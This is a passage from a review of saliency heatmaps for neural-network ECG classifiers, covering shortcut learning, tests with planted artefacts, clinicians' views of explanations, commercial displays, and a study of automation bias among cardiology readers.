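No single check is conclusive. Removing a wave may have little effect because another lead contains the same information, and accuracy can fall at a new hospital simply because its patients are different.

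The heatmap for Hicks and colleagues' PR interval network greatly overstated the importance of the T wave. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, but the heatmap also highlighted the T wave. The researchers suggest that the network needs to process the whole ECG before focusing on a smaller part. Yet removing the T wave raised the average error only from 2.7 to 3.8 ms, whereas removing the P wave raised it to 33 ms.

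Wagner and colleagues clustered infarctions by their heatmaps, without giving the clustering algorithm the locations. This separated anterior from inferior infarctions with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for clustering the ECGs themselves and 61% for the network's hidden features. Calling every infarction inferior would have been 64% accurate. The 90% is a best case, because they used the true locations to choose the clustering settings. They later found a likely case of wrong labels.

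They then applied the method to infarctions of the front wall and the septum, the wall between the ventricles, for which the dataset had no subgroups. The heatmaps formed two clusters. In one, the R wave was missing from V1 to V3, as expected after a severe infarction, and in the other a small R wave remained. In the second cluster from LeNet's heatmaps, 69% of the patients were women, compared with 53% of all patients with this diagnosis. LeNet gave the patients in this cluster a mean probability of only 0.27 for anterior infarction and 0.41 for a normal ECG.

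A closer look at ten of these women's ECGs supported the network's results, which had cast doubt on the recorded diagnoses. The ECGs would count as normal variants under current standards, but the standards in use when the dataset was created led to a diagnosis of infarction. Comparing the heatmaps only with the recorded diagnoses would have made the network appear to be wrong.

The downslope of the R wave is still the best-supported candidate for a new sign in these studies, but the decisive experiment is missing. Researchers could make the downslope slightly steeper or flatter, leave the rest of the ECG unchanged and see whether the predicted sex changes. For age, they could do the same with the length or shape of the P wave in V1. Neither Hempel and colleagues nor Berger and colleagues report either experiment.

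## Can heatmaps reveal that a model relies on the wrong features?

A heatmap can reveal that a model relies on a wrong feature if the feature appears in a specific part of the tracing, the attribution method highlights that part, and the viewer knows the feature shouldn't affect the prediction. A burst of noise in one lead can meet all three conditions, but a machine's filter setting can't because it affects every sample. In the documented ECG cases, signs of a problem mostly came from testing models on new patients or at new hospitals, and heatmaps at best suggested a reason for it.

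### How shortcuts get into ECG data

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists several sources of shortcuts in medical images, including scanners, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances. ECGs have equivalents of all of these. If a hospital records emergency patients on one brand of machine and outpatients on another, and heart attacks are more common among the emergency patients, a network can reduce its training error by recognising the machine. Plagwitz, at the University of Münster, points out that devices and preprocessing can alter the result even when every recording has twelve leads, lasts ten seconds and is sampled 500 times per second.

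Age can have the same effect. Many heart diseases become more common with age, and networks can estimate age from an ECG, so a model can gain accuracy by assigning a higher probability of disease to ECGs that look older. Treatment can also change the ECG. A pacemaker adds narrow spikes to the tracing, and the drug digoxin can make the ST segment sag. A model meant to detect heart failure may instead detect people whom doctors are already treating for it.

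A network trained on labels from older software, such as the 12SL labels in the Utrecht study, learns to imitate that software, including any uncorrected mistakes.

The clearest ECG example of training data that could lead a model to learn shortcuts comes from work on Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find infected people who should have a blood test. One of the public training datasets, SaMi-Trop, contained 1,631 ECGs from Brazil, all from patients with the disease. Another, PTB-XL, contained ECGs from German patients, whom the organisers assumed to be uninfected. In a third, much larger dataset from Brazil, about 2% of cases were positive, based on patients' own reports.

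Models were scored by the share of all infected patients they ranked among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted probabilities. Random ranking would score 0.05. The median score was 0.279 on the validation data, which the teams never saw. It fell to 0.236 on ECGs from similar patients recorded with different machines and practices, and to 0.100 on a dataset that also had more people without symptoms. The fall to 0.100 can't all be due to shortcuts, because people with little heart damage give a model less to detect.

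Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening*, trained their entry only on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL, so recognising the dataset was enough to identify the disease. They gave both datasets the same filtering, sampling rate and scaling, but a simple yes-or-no model still overfitted quickly. They suspected that hidden differences in hardware or electrode placement were the cause, so they added a second output that predicted the dataset and trained the shared layers to make that prediction inaccurate.

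The model scored 0.824 in cross-validation but only 0.173 on the hidden test data, which put it 31st out of 41 teams. The two scores aren't directly comparable. About 7% of the training ECGs were positive (1,631 of 23,430), so the top 5% could contain at most 72% of the positives. Dong and colleagues must therefore have calculated the 0.824 differently or used a different mix of ECGs. They attribute the poor test result partly to the link between disease and dataset, which their extra training had not removed.

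### Beats from the same patient in training and test data

A person's heartbeats resemble one another. If a developer splits a dataset by beat instead of by patient, a network can do well on the test by recognising patients from the training data.

Jones, Deligianni and Dalton (2022) measured this effect in *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps*, using the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, which has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 patients. They trained a convolutional network to sort beats into eight classes and scored it with F1, which combines the share of a class's beats that the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The average F1 was 0.85 when they split the data by beat and 0.36 when they tested on five new patients.

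Much of that fall comes from the averaging. The five patients had no beats in four of the eight classes, and the published average matches a calculation that counts each of those classes as 0. For the other four classes, the average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.72. Most of this drop came from atrial premature beats, which start too early in the atria. Their F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.10, while F1 for normal and paced beats hardly changed.

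Jones and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the median heatmap for each class of beat, since a consistent bias is hard to see in single ECGs. Ventricular escape beats, which the ventricles produce when the normal signal fails to arrive, had strong colour on the QRS complex in the second lead but almost none in the first. Most of these beats came from one patient, so the network may have learned that patient's noise.

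The maps for normal and atrial premature beats were nearly identical, with colour on the QRS in the first lead and at the end of the second. Jones and colleagues suggest that the network was measuring the length of the beat. This would have been easy, because they had filled the end of each short beat with zeros. Length is a sensible clue to an early beat, but it also depends on the patient's usual heart rate, and the heatmap can't show whether the network had learned to detect early beats or just a fast usual heart rate.

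Neither suspicion has been confirmed. The five new patients had no ventricular escape beats, so the test could not show whether the network would fail on that class. The heatmaps provided two specific ideas to investigate in a model whose scores looked excellent, but only the split by patient showed that the model had a problem.

### Which shortcuts have a place on the tracing?

| Shortcut | Where it is in the ECG | What a heatmap could show |
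|---|---|---|
| Pacing spike | A narrow line just before a P wave or QRS complex | Colour on the spike |
| Burst of noise or loose electrode | One stretch, often in one lead | Colour on the noise, if the method separates the leads |
| Padding at the end of a recording | After the last real sample | Colour where there is no heartbeat |
| Effect of a drug or procedure | Often in the same waves as the disease | Colour in the expected place |
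| Age or sex | The shape of every beat | Colour on ordinary waves |
| Identity of a patient seen in training | The shape of every beat | Colour on ordinary waves |
| Filter setting or recording device | Every sample | Nothing distinctive |
| Mistakes copied from older software | In the labels, not the ECG | Colour on the waves that the software measures |

*Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis* (Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of problems that do have a location on the ECG. The researchers used Grad-CAM to examine the mistakes of their network, which sorted fast heart rhythms into five classes. The network sometimes misclassified the wide QRS complexes produced by a pacemaker as ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm that also has wide complexes. It also seemed to treat noise as extra P waves, which led it to report atrial flutter too often. These findings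 are useful to a developer, but the researchers already knew that the predictions were wrong.

For a filter setting, the heatmap may look convincing. Many ECG machines use filters that smooth out fast changes in voltage. A network could recognise such a filter by adding up the squared jumps between neighbouring samples:

f(x) = Σ [x(t) − x(t − 1)]²

A heavily smoothed ECG gives a smaller total. The gradient at each sample is

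∂f/∂x(t) = 2 · [2x(t) − x(t − 1) − x(t + 1)]

The expression in brackets measures how sharply the tracing bends at time t, and an ECG normally bends most sharply in the QRS complex. A Saliency heatmap of this filter detector would therefore colour the QRS. If the model were supposed to detect bundle branch block, a cardiologist would see nothing wrong with that heatmap.

### Planting an artefact on purpose

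Researchers can add a shortcut to the training data and test whether explanations reveal it. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) did this with PTB-XL by replacing the first second of lead II with a constant high value in half of the ECGs labelled with left ventricular hypertrophy. They then trained a network to recognise 23 conditions.

The network learned the shortcut. Its false positive rate for hypertrophy was below 0.5% on normal test ECGs, but rose to 43% when Pahde and colleagues added the artefact to every test ECG. Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, so a developer who checked nothing else could easily have missed the problem.

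The explanations revealed the artefact. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation assigned 48% of the total score to the first second, compared with 10% for an even spread over the recording. Pahde and colleagues also grouped ECGs by their scores in a hidden layer, a technique meant to find unusual cases. The altered ECGs formed a coherent group, but they did not stand out as unusual because they made up half of the class. A search for outliers can therefore miss a common shortcut. A related method that sorts predictions into typical strategies found the artefact more clearly.

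Pahde and colleagues then tried to correct the network in several ways. The results show how loosely the heatmap score follows the network's behaviour:

| Correction | False positives for hypertrophy when the artefact is present | Share of heatmap score in the first second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 48% |
| Penalise input gradients in the first second | 32% | 57% |
| Penalise sensitivity to the artefact in a hidden layer | 9% | 26% |
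| Remove the artefact's direction from a hidden layer, without retraining | 2% | 28% |

Penalising the gradients reduced false positives but increased the artefact's share of the score. The last method nearly eliminated false positives, yet the first second still had almost three times the share it would have if the score were spread evenly. A developer who judged these corrections by the heatmap alone would have rejected the gradient penalty, even though it helped a little, and might have thought that the last network still depended heavily on the artefact.

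This was also an easy test, because a technician would notice a full second of constant voltage without a heatmap, and the researchers knew what they had planted. Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) cites a paper by Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim whose title states that explanations calculated after training "may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation".

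Pahde and colleagues did not test an ECG artefact that had no specific location, so the closest evidence comes from their chest X-rays. They brightened 10% of the X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. One network's accuracy was 81% on ordinary X-rays but 42% when they brightened all of them. They did not calculate how much of the heatmap score fell on the artefact, because brightness has no location in the image. In another network, grouping the X-rays by their hidden-layer scores separated the brightened ones, but images chosen to illustrate what individual units responded to did not make the brightness obvious. A person would still have had to work out what the grouped X-rays had in common.

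Rulers often appear beside malignant moles in photographs of skin, and one network had learned to use them. Although rulers have clear edges, the photographs containing them did not form a group when Pahde and colleagues grouped the heatmaps. They formed one only when the researchers used scores from a hidden layer instead.

A heatmap may also fail to show which lead the model relied on. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) tested attribution methods on artificial data in which the informative parts were known. Even for networks with over 95% accuracy, the methods sometimes found the right moment but not the right feature at that moment. In an ECG, a heatmap could similarly mark the time of a burst of noise without showing which lead contained it, and the cardiologist might see the colour on a normal wave in another lead.

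### When the colour is exactly where it should be

Developers often argue that a model is sound because its heatmap highlights the region a cardiologist would examine. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* makes this argument for its atrial tachycardia network. The network was designed to distinguish typical atrial flutter, in which the electrical wave circles through a strip of tissue in the right atrium, from other atrial tachycardias. The distinction matters because ablation, which destroys a small amount of heart tissue, usually cures typical flutter in one procedure but is less successful for the others.

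The labels came from catheter recordings inside the heart, so they did not depend on anyone's reading of the ECG. On 57 test patients, the network was 86% accurate, compared with a median of 79% for nine heart-rhythm specialists.

If the Saliency heatmaps correctly show that the network used the atrial waves and not the QRS complex or T wave, they are evidence that it didn't rely on some shortcuts. One such shortcut is the ventricular rate, which averaged 103 beats per minute in the test patients with other tachycardias and 89 in those with typical flutter. A network that relied on this difference would probably need the QRS complexes. The network also couldn't have used differences between recording systems, because all the ECGs came from one system.

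But the argument fails if the shortcut is in the atrial waves. Of the 141 patients with other tachycardias, 94 had had an ablation, compared with 11 of the 147 with typical flutter. Ablation leaves scars, which can change the shape of the atrial waves. A rule could ignore the ECG and predict "other tachycardia" for everyone with a previous ablation and "typical flutter" for everyone else. It would be right for 230 of the 288 patients (80%), which is about as accurate as the specialists, who saw only the ECGs.

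Nobody has shown that the network detects scars, but if it does, its heatmaps would still colour the atrial waves. Previous ablation is relevant, since doctors also treat it as a reason to suspect another tachycardia. The risk is that the network's output might steer a patient with both scars and typical flutter away from a procedure that would probably work.

In one misclassified example, the heatmap highlighted the QRS complex, which the paper suggests may explain the error. In the other misclassified examples, the network again did not focus on the QRS complex or T wave. Colour in the expected region therefore did little to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. That region is also large, because in typical flutter the atrial waves continue throughout the recording. The paper acknowledges that its heatmaps can't identify the exact shapes the network used or the relative importance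 of the leads.

### Checks that don't depend on a heatmap

Unlike the alternatives, testing at other hospitals doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut beforehand, which is a great advantage. Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022) began their study, *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, because a promising model for detecting a weak left ventricle had unexpectedly become less accurate in outside data. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues examine a way to build this check into development by using data from several sources. For instance, a developer can test on each hospital in turn after training on the others.

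However, a network can stay accurate at other hospitals by using a shortcut that also works there. If patients with other atrial tachycardias are more likely at most hospitals to have had an ablation, a network that detects ablation scars would still do well on data from another hospital.

Subgroup analysis can find that kind of shortcut, provided someone suspects it. For breast X-rays, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, compare a model's performance on cases where the shortcut points to the right answer and cases where it points to the wrong one. Their data had the same weakness as the Chagas data. About 3% of the American exams showed cancer, compared with 34% of the British ones, so recognising the country would help a network predict cancer.

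In the atrial tachycardia study, relying on signs of ablation would give the wrong answer for 58 of the 288 patients: the 47 with other tachycardias who had never had an ablation and the 11 with typical flutter who had had one. If the network were much less accurate for these 58 than for the other patients, it would probably be using this shortcut. The test set contains only about a dozen such patients if they are evenly distributed, so the researchers would have to use cross-validation on the full dataset.

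Another check is to train a small classifier to predict the suspected confounder, such as ablation history or the type of machine, from the values in one of the model's hidden layers. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is less likely to be using that information, although a more complex classifier might still find it. If it does better, the information is available to the model, but the model may not be using it. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, 2020) gives evidence that networks use such information when it helps. Its networks could identify a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.96 and age with an AUROC above 0.90. When these traits were linked to the diagnosis in the training data, the networks tended to rely on them and performed poorly on patients for whom the link did not hold.

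The most direct check is to remove the suspected feature and retrain the model. Tsue and colleagues did this with the view markers printed on breast X-rays, and an ECG developer could do the same with pacing spikes. If accuracy then falls at the original hospital but rises elsewhere, the feature was probably a shortcut. A feature that is spread over the whole signal is harder to remove. Dong and colleagues filtered their two datasets identically, but the datasets remained distinguishable. Removing a feature can also damage useful information. When Pahde and colleagues removed the brightness signal from one chest X-ray network without retraining it, accuracy on ordinary X-rays fell from 81% to 72%.

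Changing only the test ECGs takes less work. Pahde and colleagues' 43% false positive rate came from a check of this kind, and the counterfactual ECGs discussed later are based on the same idea. To test whether a model depends on a filter, a developer can take recordings made with little filtering, apply several machines' filter settings to each one and compare the predictions. Every version has the same patient and heartbeat, so any change in the prediction must come from the filter.

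## What do clinicians think of heatmaps, and how are they shown in practice?

In small studies, clinicians generally welcome ECG displays with highlighting, but they give individual heatmaps middling ratings. Few commercial products seem to use heatmaps. Most of the evidence consists of opinions, which can't show whether heatmaps improve diagnosis.

### Three clinicians and 100 ECGs

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) asked three clinicians to review heatmaps for 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The heatmaps were for a network that detects occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a heart attack caused by complete blockage of a coronary artery. Patients with OMI need urgent treatment to reopen the artery, but many of their ECGs lack the classic ST elevation.

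The clinicians first judged the likelihood of OMI from the ordinary tracing, then looked at the heatmap and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3. The mean rating was 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness in identifying or ruling out OMI. Confidence in the model's predictions was higher, at 1.71.

It isn't clear whether the heatmaps produced this confidence. The clinicians had already read each ECG, and their readings were about as accurate as the model's (an AUROC of 0.855 compared with 0.872). They probably agreed with the model often, and that alone could have made them confident in it. The heatmaps may also have raised their confidence, even if they seemed only slightly helpful. To separate these effects, the study would have needed ratings from clinicians who saw the predictions without heatmaps. The accuracy figures don't measure the heatmaps' effect, because the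 clinicians made their readings before seeing them.

Three raters are also too few to show what clinicians in general would think, however many ECGs they review. For example, if the raters' individual averages for helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.24 points on either side of 0.66 and include zero. Three raters can still be enough to find a recurring fault, and they did find one here.

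### Why leads I and aVL stood out

The clinicians noticed that the heatmaps often emphasised leads I and aVL, even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues attribute this to the network's spatial layers, which combine the twelve leads.

The network was probably the one that Riek, Akcakaya and colleagues (2024) described in *ECG-SMART-NET*. They trained and tested theirs on 10,893 median-beat ECGs and computed saliency heatmaps for 83 OMI cases. Leads aVL and I again contributed most on average, although the most important leads varied between patients.

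The early layers of ECG-SMART-NET apply the same filters to each lead separately. A later layer combines the leads, and the paper lists no nonlinear step after it. If the list is complete, the final score is a weighted sum:

z = b + Σ c_k(lead) · A_k(lead, t)

Here A_k(lead, t) is the response of filter k in one lead at time t, and the sum covers all filters, leads and times. The weights c are the same for every patient. If training gives leads I and aVL large weights, a small change in their voltage tends to change the score a lot, so a saliency map can highlight them even in a patient whose ST elevation is in V2 to V4.

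Large weights for these leads could make medical sense. Suppose an infarction of the lower wall raises the ST segment by 2 mm in lead III and 1 mm in lead II. The ST segment is then 1 mm too low in lead I (II minus III) and 1.5 mm too low in aVL (half of I minus III). The cardiologist sees the elevation in II and III, while the network may rely on the matching depression in I and aVL. Leads I and aVL can also help detect an infarction of the heart's side wall, which often raises the ST segment in both.

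The preprocessing may also contribute, because the researchers scaled each lead separately. This enlarges small shifts in low-voltage leads, and aVL is often one of them. The *ECG-SMART-NET* paper suggests another possibility, that the test set happened to contain more blockages in certain arteries.

If the network really relies on I and aVL, the heatmap is faithful but unhelpful to a doctor who wants to find the most abnormal lead. A more serious possibility is that saturation makes the Saliency heatmap pale on the lead that decides the prediction. Researchers could check this by flattening the ST segments in the chest leads of patients who have ST elevation there. If the predicted probability fell sharply, those leads were important and the heatmap had failed to show it.

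### What 23 clinicians want from ECG software

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 clinicians in the UK's National Health Service, including emergency doctors, cardiologists, anaesthetists, critical care doctors, general practitioners and junior doctors.

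Most clinicians in the study distrusted the automatic interpretations that ECG machines already print. They called these interpretations "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several had learned during training to ignore them. Less experienced doctors did not feel confident enough to dismiss the software, according to the study's preprint (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2024). One junior doctor was terrified when the machine reported an infarction with ST elevation that the doctor could not see.

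The same clinicians were optimistic about future AI, which they seemed to regard as a different kind of technology. Most felt no need to know how it reached a decision, as long as it was highly accurate. An emergency doctor said that with so much else to deal with, "I actually want to know less." A few disagreed, partly because they wanted to know an algorithm's weaknesses.

These answers depend on how the question was framed. The researchers defined explainability as the ability to understand *all* the steps by which an algorithm produces its output. A doctor could consider that unnecessary and still want a short reason for the result. The question also assumed high accuracy, which removes much of the need for an explanation. In practice, even an accurate model makes mistakes, and the doctor wants to know whether it has made one with this patient.

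In a survey of acute-care clinicians, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. The survey is compatible with the previous study despite the apparent conflict, because a clinician can trust a system more after an explanation and still be willing to use an accurate one without it.

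The interviewees liked visual output, but Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues showed them ECGs coloured by a rule-based program, not neural-network heatmaps. The program coloured the ECG according to the length of the QT interval, with cool colours for normal and warm colours for prolonged, so each colour stood for a measurement that a doctor could check. The interviewees' approval may not extend to attribution scores, which have no such fixed meaning.

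Clinicians may not make this distinction, as it seemed to be of secondary importance to the interviewees that the display came from explainable rules. One said that highlighting shows that the system has "spotted that bit", which "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". That inference is reasonable for the QT display, but it could be wrong for a heatmap that colours the QRS complex regardless of what the model has learned. A consultant warned that drawing attention to one part of the ECG means neglecting another. Some interviewees wanted to be able to switch AI features on only when needed.

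### A heatmap that the user can check at once

Heatmaps may be more useful for showing why an ECG's quality is poor. Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian company, sends ECGs from clinics to doctors elsewhere. About 7.5% of its medical exams are of poor quality, and staff often discover this only after the patient has left, so some patients from remote areas have to make a second trip.

Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, describe a network that flags low-quality ECGs while the patient is still in the clinic. They interviewed nine people at the company involved: four technicians, three developers and two executives. Everyone found the example heatmap useful, and almost everyone considered heatmaps the best option for technicians. The interviewees thought that counterfactual explanations, which showed a corrected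 version of the ECG, would be useful for training, and that a written summary of the model's data and limits was more suitable for executives and doctors.

When a heatmap highlights a noisy lead, a technician can check the electrode, repeat the recording and see whether the noise has gone, whereas a doctor whose patient may have OMI has to wait for coronary imaging. The network also takes an image of the whole ECG page as input, and each lead has its own place on that page. Grad-CAM, the method Lucic and colleagues planned to use, can therefore highlight a particular lead, which it often can't do in networks that combine the leads in their first layer.

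The model's accuracy limits the benefit. At the company's usual rate of poor-quality exams, 68% of the model's flags were correct, but it found only 42% of the poor ECGs. Among 1,000 ECGs, it would flag about 46, of which about 15 would be good enough to use. A heatmap could help a technician recognise those 15 false alarms. It couldn't help with the more than 40 poor ECGs that the model would miss, because they would have no flag to explain. Some faults also aren't visible as noise, and a tracing can look clean even when the electrodes are in the wrong places.

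### What commercial products display

PMcardio, an app that interprets ECGs from photographs or digital files, includes a heatmap. Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025) describes two kinds of explanation, which users of certain paid plans can open after the app reports a possible heart attack. The first is an influence score for each lead, which the software calculates by removing the lead and measuring how much the prediction changes. Leads with little or no effect get no score. The second is the heatmap, which is blue shading behind the tracing that is darker where the signal matters more to the prediction. The model analyses 2.5-second segments of the ECG.

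The lead scores are a form of occlusion, so they can underestimate a lead's importance when other leads contain the same information. A cardiologist who sees marked ST elevation in lead III but no score beside that lead might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't used the elevation. In its description, the company doesn't explain what replaces a removed lead or how the software calculates the shading.

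The company says it provides the heatmap for every positive case. A doctor who suspects an infarction despite a negative result therefore has no heatmap to consult, although a missed infarction may be more dangerous than a false alarm.

There seems to be no published independent evaluation of this display. Powerful Medical lists the display on a product page that also presents a randomised trial of AI-assisted care. Such a trial can show whether the whole system speeds up treatment, but not whether the heatmap contributes to any improvement.

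Other products appear to deliver mainly results. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz report that Viz.ai sends alerts to doctors' phones, Anumana puts probability scores into the ECG viewer of the patient's record, and Eko Health adds risk assessments to clinical notes. They don't mention heatmaps in any of these products, though some may exist. Cardiologs has published heatmaps of its research models in *Deep Learning in Cardiology*, including a model that predicts atrial fibrillation from a day of monitoring, but this doesn't show that its customers see them.

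### Liking, understanding and benefit

A clinician can like a heatmap without understanding it, and can understand it without making better decisions. Each of these needs its own test:

| What to establish | Example of a test for an OMI model |
|---|---|
| Liking | Ask clinicians how helpful they found the heatmap |
| Understanding | Ask them to predict how the output will change if a given lead returns to normal, then run the model |
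| Benefit | Compare the diagnoses of clinicians who see the prediction alone with those of clinicians who also see the heatmap |

Most studies of clinicians' views have measured only whether they like the explanations. All five clinical stakeholders surveyed by Beck and John preferred an example heatmap to a counterfactual display, because the heatmap clearly marked the relevant part of the ECG. The actual network's heatmaps were less clear than the example they had preferred. They varied between heartbeats of the same type, and for atrial premature beats they did not consistently match human reasoning.

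In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP values "increases trust" in the model's prediction. The paper calls the results strong validation of its explanations, but a table note correctly says that the survey is not prospective clinical validation. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and the cardiologists' agreement can't show whether it is.

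The development of AF'fective, an app for monitoring patients after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation, shows that how much clinicians like an explanation can differ from how well they understand it. In *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, She, Siriaraya and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 cardiologists in three stages. Physicians told the team that Grad-CAM colouring of the tracing didn't help them interpret the ECG, so the team dropped it. They replaced the neural network with a statistical model that uses seven named features, such as a P wave longer than 125 ms, and showed how much each feature contributed.

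Seven cardiologists then tested the app and were mostly positive. But they tended to treat each feature as something to correct, and one asked what to do about each item. A long P wave may help predict atrial fibrillation without causing it, so shortening it might not lower the risk. She and her colleagues warn against treating the features as causes.

The cardiologists rated the reliability of the app's information at 3.38 out of 5 without knowing how well the model performed. The researchers see this as a sign that explanations encourage adoption. The rating is also a reason for concern, because the model's specificity was 58%, so it wrongly classified 42% of the people who did not develop the condition as high-risk. The model was also trained on data about *new* atrial fibrillation, but the app presented the result as the risk of *recurrence* after treatment. The explanations gave the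 cardiologists no way to judge how much either problem mattered.

Low ratings can be misleading too. The two physicians who lost confidence in the sex-prediction network of Storås and colleagues had some reason to be cautious, since the network was wrong about a quarter of the time. Averages can also hide rare but important benefits. If heatmaps helped doctors correct the diagnosis in 5 of 100 patients, and doctors rated them +3 in those cases and 0 in the other 95, the mean rating would be only 0.15. Heatmaps that only confirmed what doctors already saw could score higher.

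Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz conclude that clinicians mostly treat heatmaps as reassurance and seldom change a patient's management because of them. Testing this requires comparing decisions made with and without heatmaps, and Lucic and colleagues designed such a comparison for technicians. Six clinics would test three conditions: no AI, a quality warning alone, and a quality warning with a heatmap. Each clinic would use two of the conditions, switching halfway through. The researchers planned to record which ECGs the technicians repeated and ask doctors which ones had needed repeating. Technicians would also answer questions about their trust in the system, so the trial could show whether the version they trusted more also led to better recordings.

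## Do explanations make ECG readers more accurate or better at rejecting wrong advice?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing ECG readers who see only a neural network's prediction with readers who also see its heatmap. In the two closest experiments, people rather than a network wrote the explanations or marked the tracing. In the first, written explanations barely changed accuracy but made readers more likely to give up a correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong. In the second, marking the relevant segments changed where physicians looked, but it isn't clear that the marks made them more accurate. One team has registered a trial with real heatmaps but doesn't seem to have published results yet.

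### Forty-four readers and a simulated AI

For *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues recruited 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena, Italy. The readers typed their diagnoses for 20 ECGs, each accompanied by a short case description. A cardiologist had picked the ECGs from a teaching collection for their complexity.

The researchers simulated the AI by deciding its advice beforehand. They made the advice correct in 14 of the 20 cases (70%) because similar readers had scored slightly below 70% in an earlier study. A cardiologist wrote the explanations, which the readers believed came from the AI, and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant to the case.

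The researchers randomly divided the readers into two groups. The 21 human-first readers gave a diagnosis before seeing any advice, then could revise it after seeing the AI's diagnosis and again after reading the explanation. The 23 AI-first readers saw the AI's diagnosis together with the ECG, gave their own diagnosis, and could revise it after reading the explanation.

| Readers | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | After the explanation |
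|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first novices | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| Human-first experts | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| AI-first novices | Not measured | 83% | 82% |
| AI-first experts | Not measured | 82% | 82% |

The advice itself helped the human-first novices a lot. The explanations then added 4 percentage points for them, 1 point for the human-first experts and nothing for the AI-first readers. The overall effect of explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). Even the 4 points may not be due to the explanations, because the readers also got another look at the ECG. A control group with the extra look but no explanation would have separated the two effects.

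The order of presentation mattered much more. AI-first readers were significantly more accurate, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest that people tend to stick with a diagnosis once they have committed to it. The human-first readers scored slightly below the 70% they would have got by copying the AI every time. The AI-first readers scored about 12 points above that 70%, so even if they accepted all 14 correct suggestions, they must have found the right diagnosis in an average of about 2.4 of the six cases the AI got wrong.

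This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. The AI-first readers never gave an unaided diagnosis, so it is unknown whether the two groups were equally skilled at the start, although they had similar levels of expertise. Many diagnoses also seem to be missing. The design called for 2,180 (three per case from 21 readers and two per case from 23), but the paper reports 1,352 responses and doesn't explain the difference. If some readers stopped early, the first cases would have too much influence on the results, and because the AI's advice was correct in all of the first five, this would inflate the accuracy of readers with advice.

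### Standing firm when the advice is wrong

Average accuracy can hide automation bias, which means giving up a correct judgement because a machine advises otherwise. Cabitza and colleagues measured this by taking the cases in which the reader was right at first and the AI was wrong:

share standing firm = cases in which the reader's final diagnosis is still right / all such cases

They also calculated the opposite measure, which is how often a reader who was wrong at first ended up with the right diagnosis when the AI was right.

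Studies need to measure both accuracy and how often readers reject wrong advice, because one can improve while the other worsens. Suppose a reader is right and the AI wrong on 10 ECGs, and the reader is wrong and the AI right on another 20. After seeing the advice alone, the reader rejects it on 8 of the 10 and accepts it on 8 of the 20, making 16 correct diagnoses. After also reading the explanations, the reader rejects the advice on only 6 of the 10 but accepts it on 12 of the 20, making 18 correct diagnoses. Accuracy has improved, but the share of wrong advice rejected has fallen from 80% to 60%.

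Similarly, in the Siena study, when the human-first readers received explanations, the share who rejected wrong advice fell significantly and the share who accepted correct advice rose significantly. (The paper shows the values only in a diagram.) The explanations therefore moved readers towards the AI's diagnosis whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations that cause such a shift could raise a novice's accuracy but lower an expert's. If we swap the numbers in the example, so that the reader is right and the AI wrong on 20 ECGs, and the AI is right and the reader wrong on 10, the same change in behaviour loses four correct diagnoses and gains two.

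The evidence on wrong advice comes from only six ECGs. The 21 human-first readers could give at most 126 final diagnoses for them, and the share of cases in which readers stood firm includes only those they got right at first. Because the significance test treated the readers as the sample, it provides some evidence about how other readers might respond to these ECGs, but little about how readers would respond to different ECGs.

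The results also combine good and bad explanations. If 40% of the explanations were flawed, eight were flawed in total. The advice was wrong in only six cases, so at least two correct suggestions came with flawed explanations. A useful explanation should be less convincing when the advice is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large user study with clinicians, found that explanations were most useful when correct ones accompanied correct advice and incorrect ones accompanied incorrect advice. Cabitza and colleagues have posted their raw data, so someone could check whether their readers resisted wrong advice more often when the explanation was also wrong.

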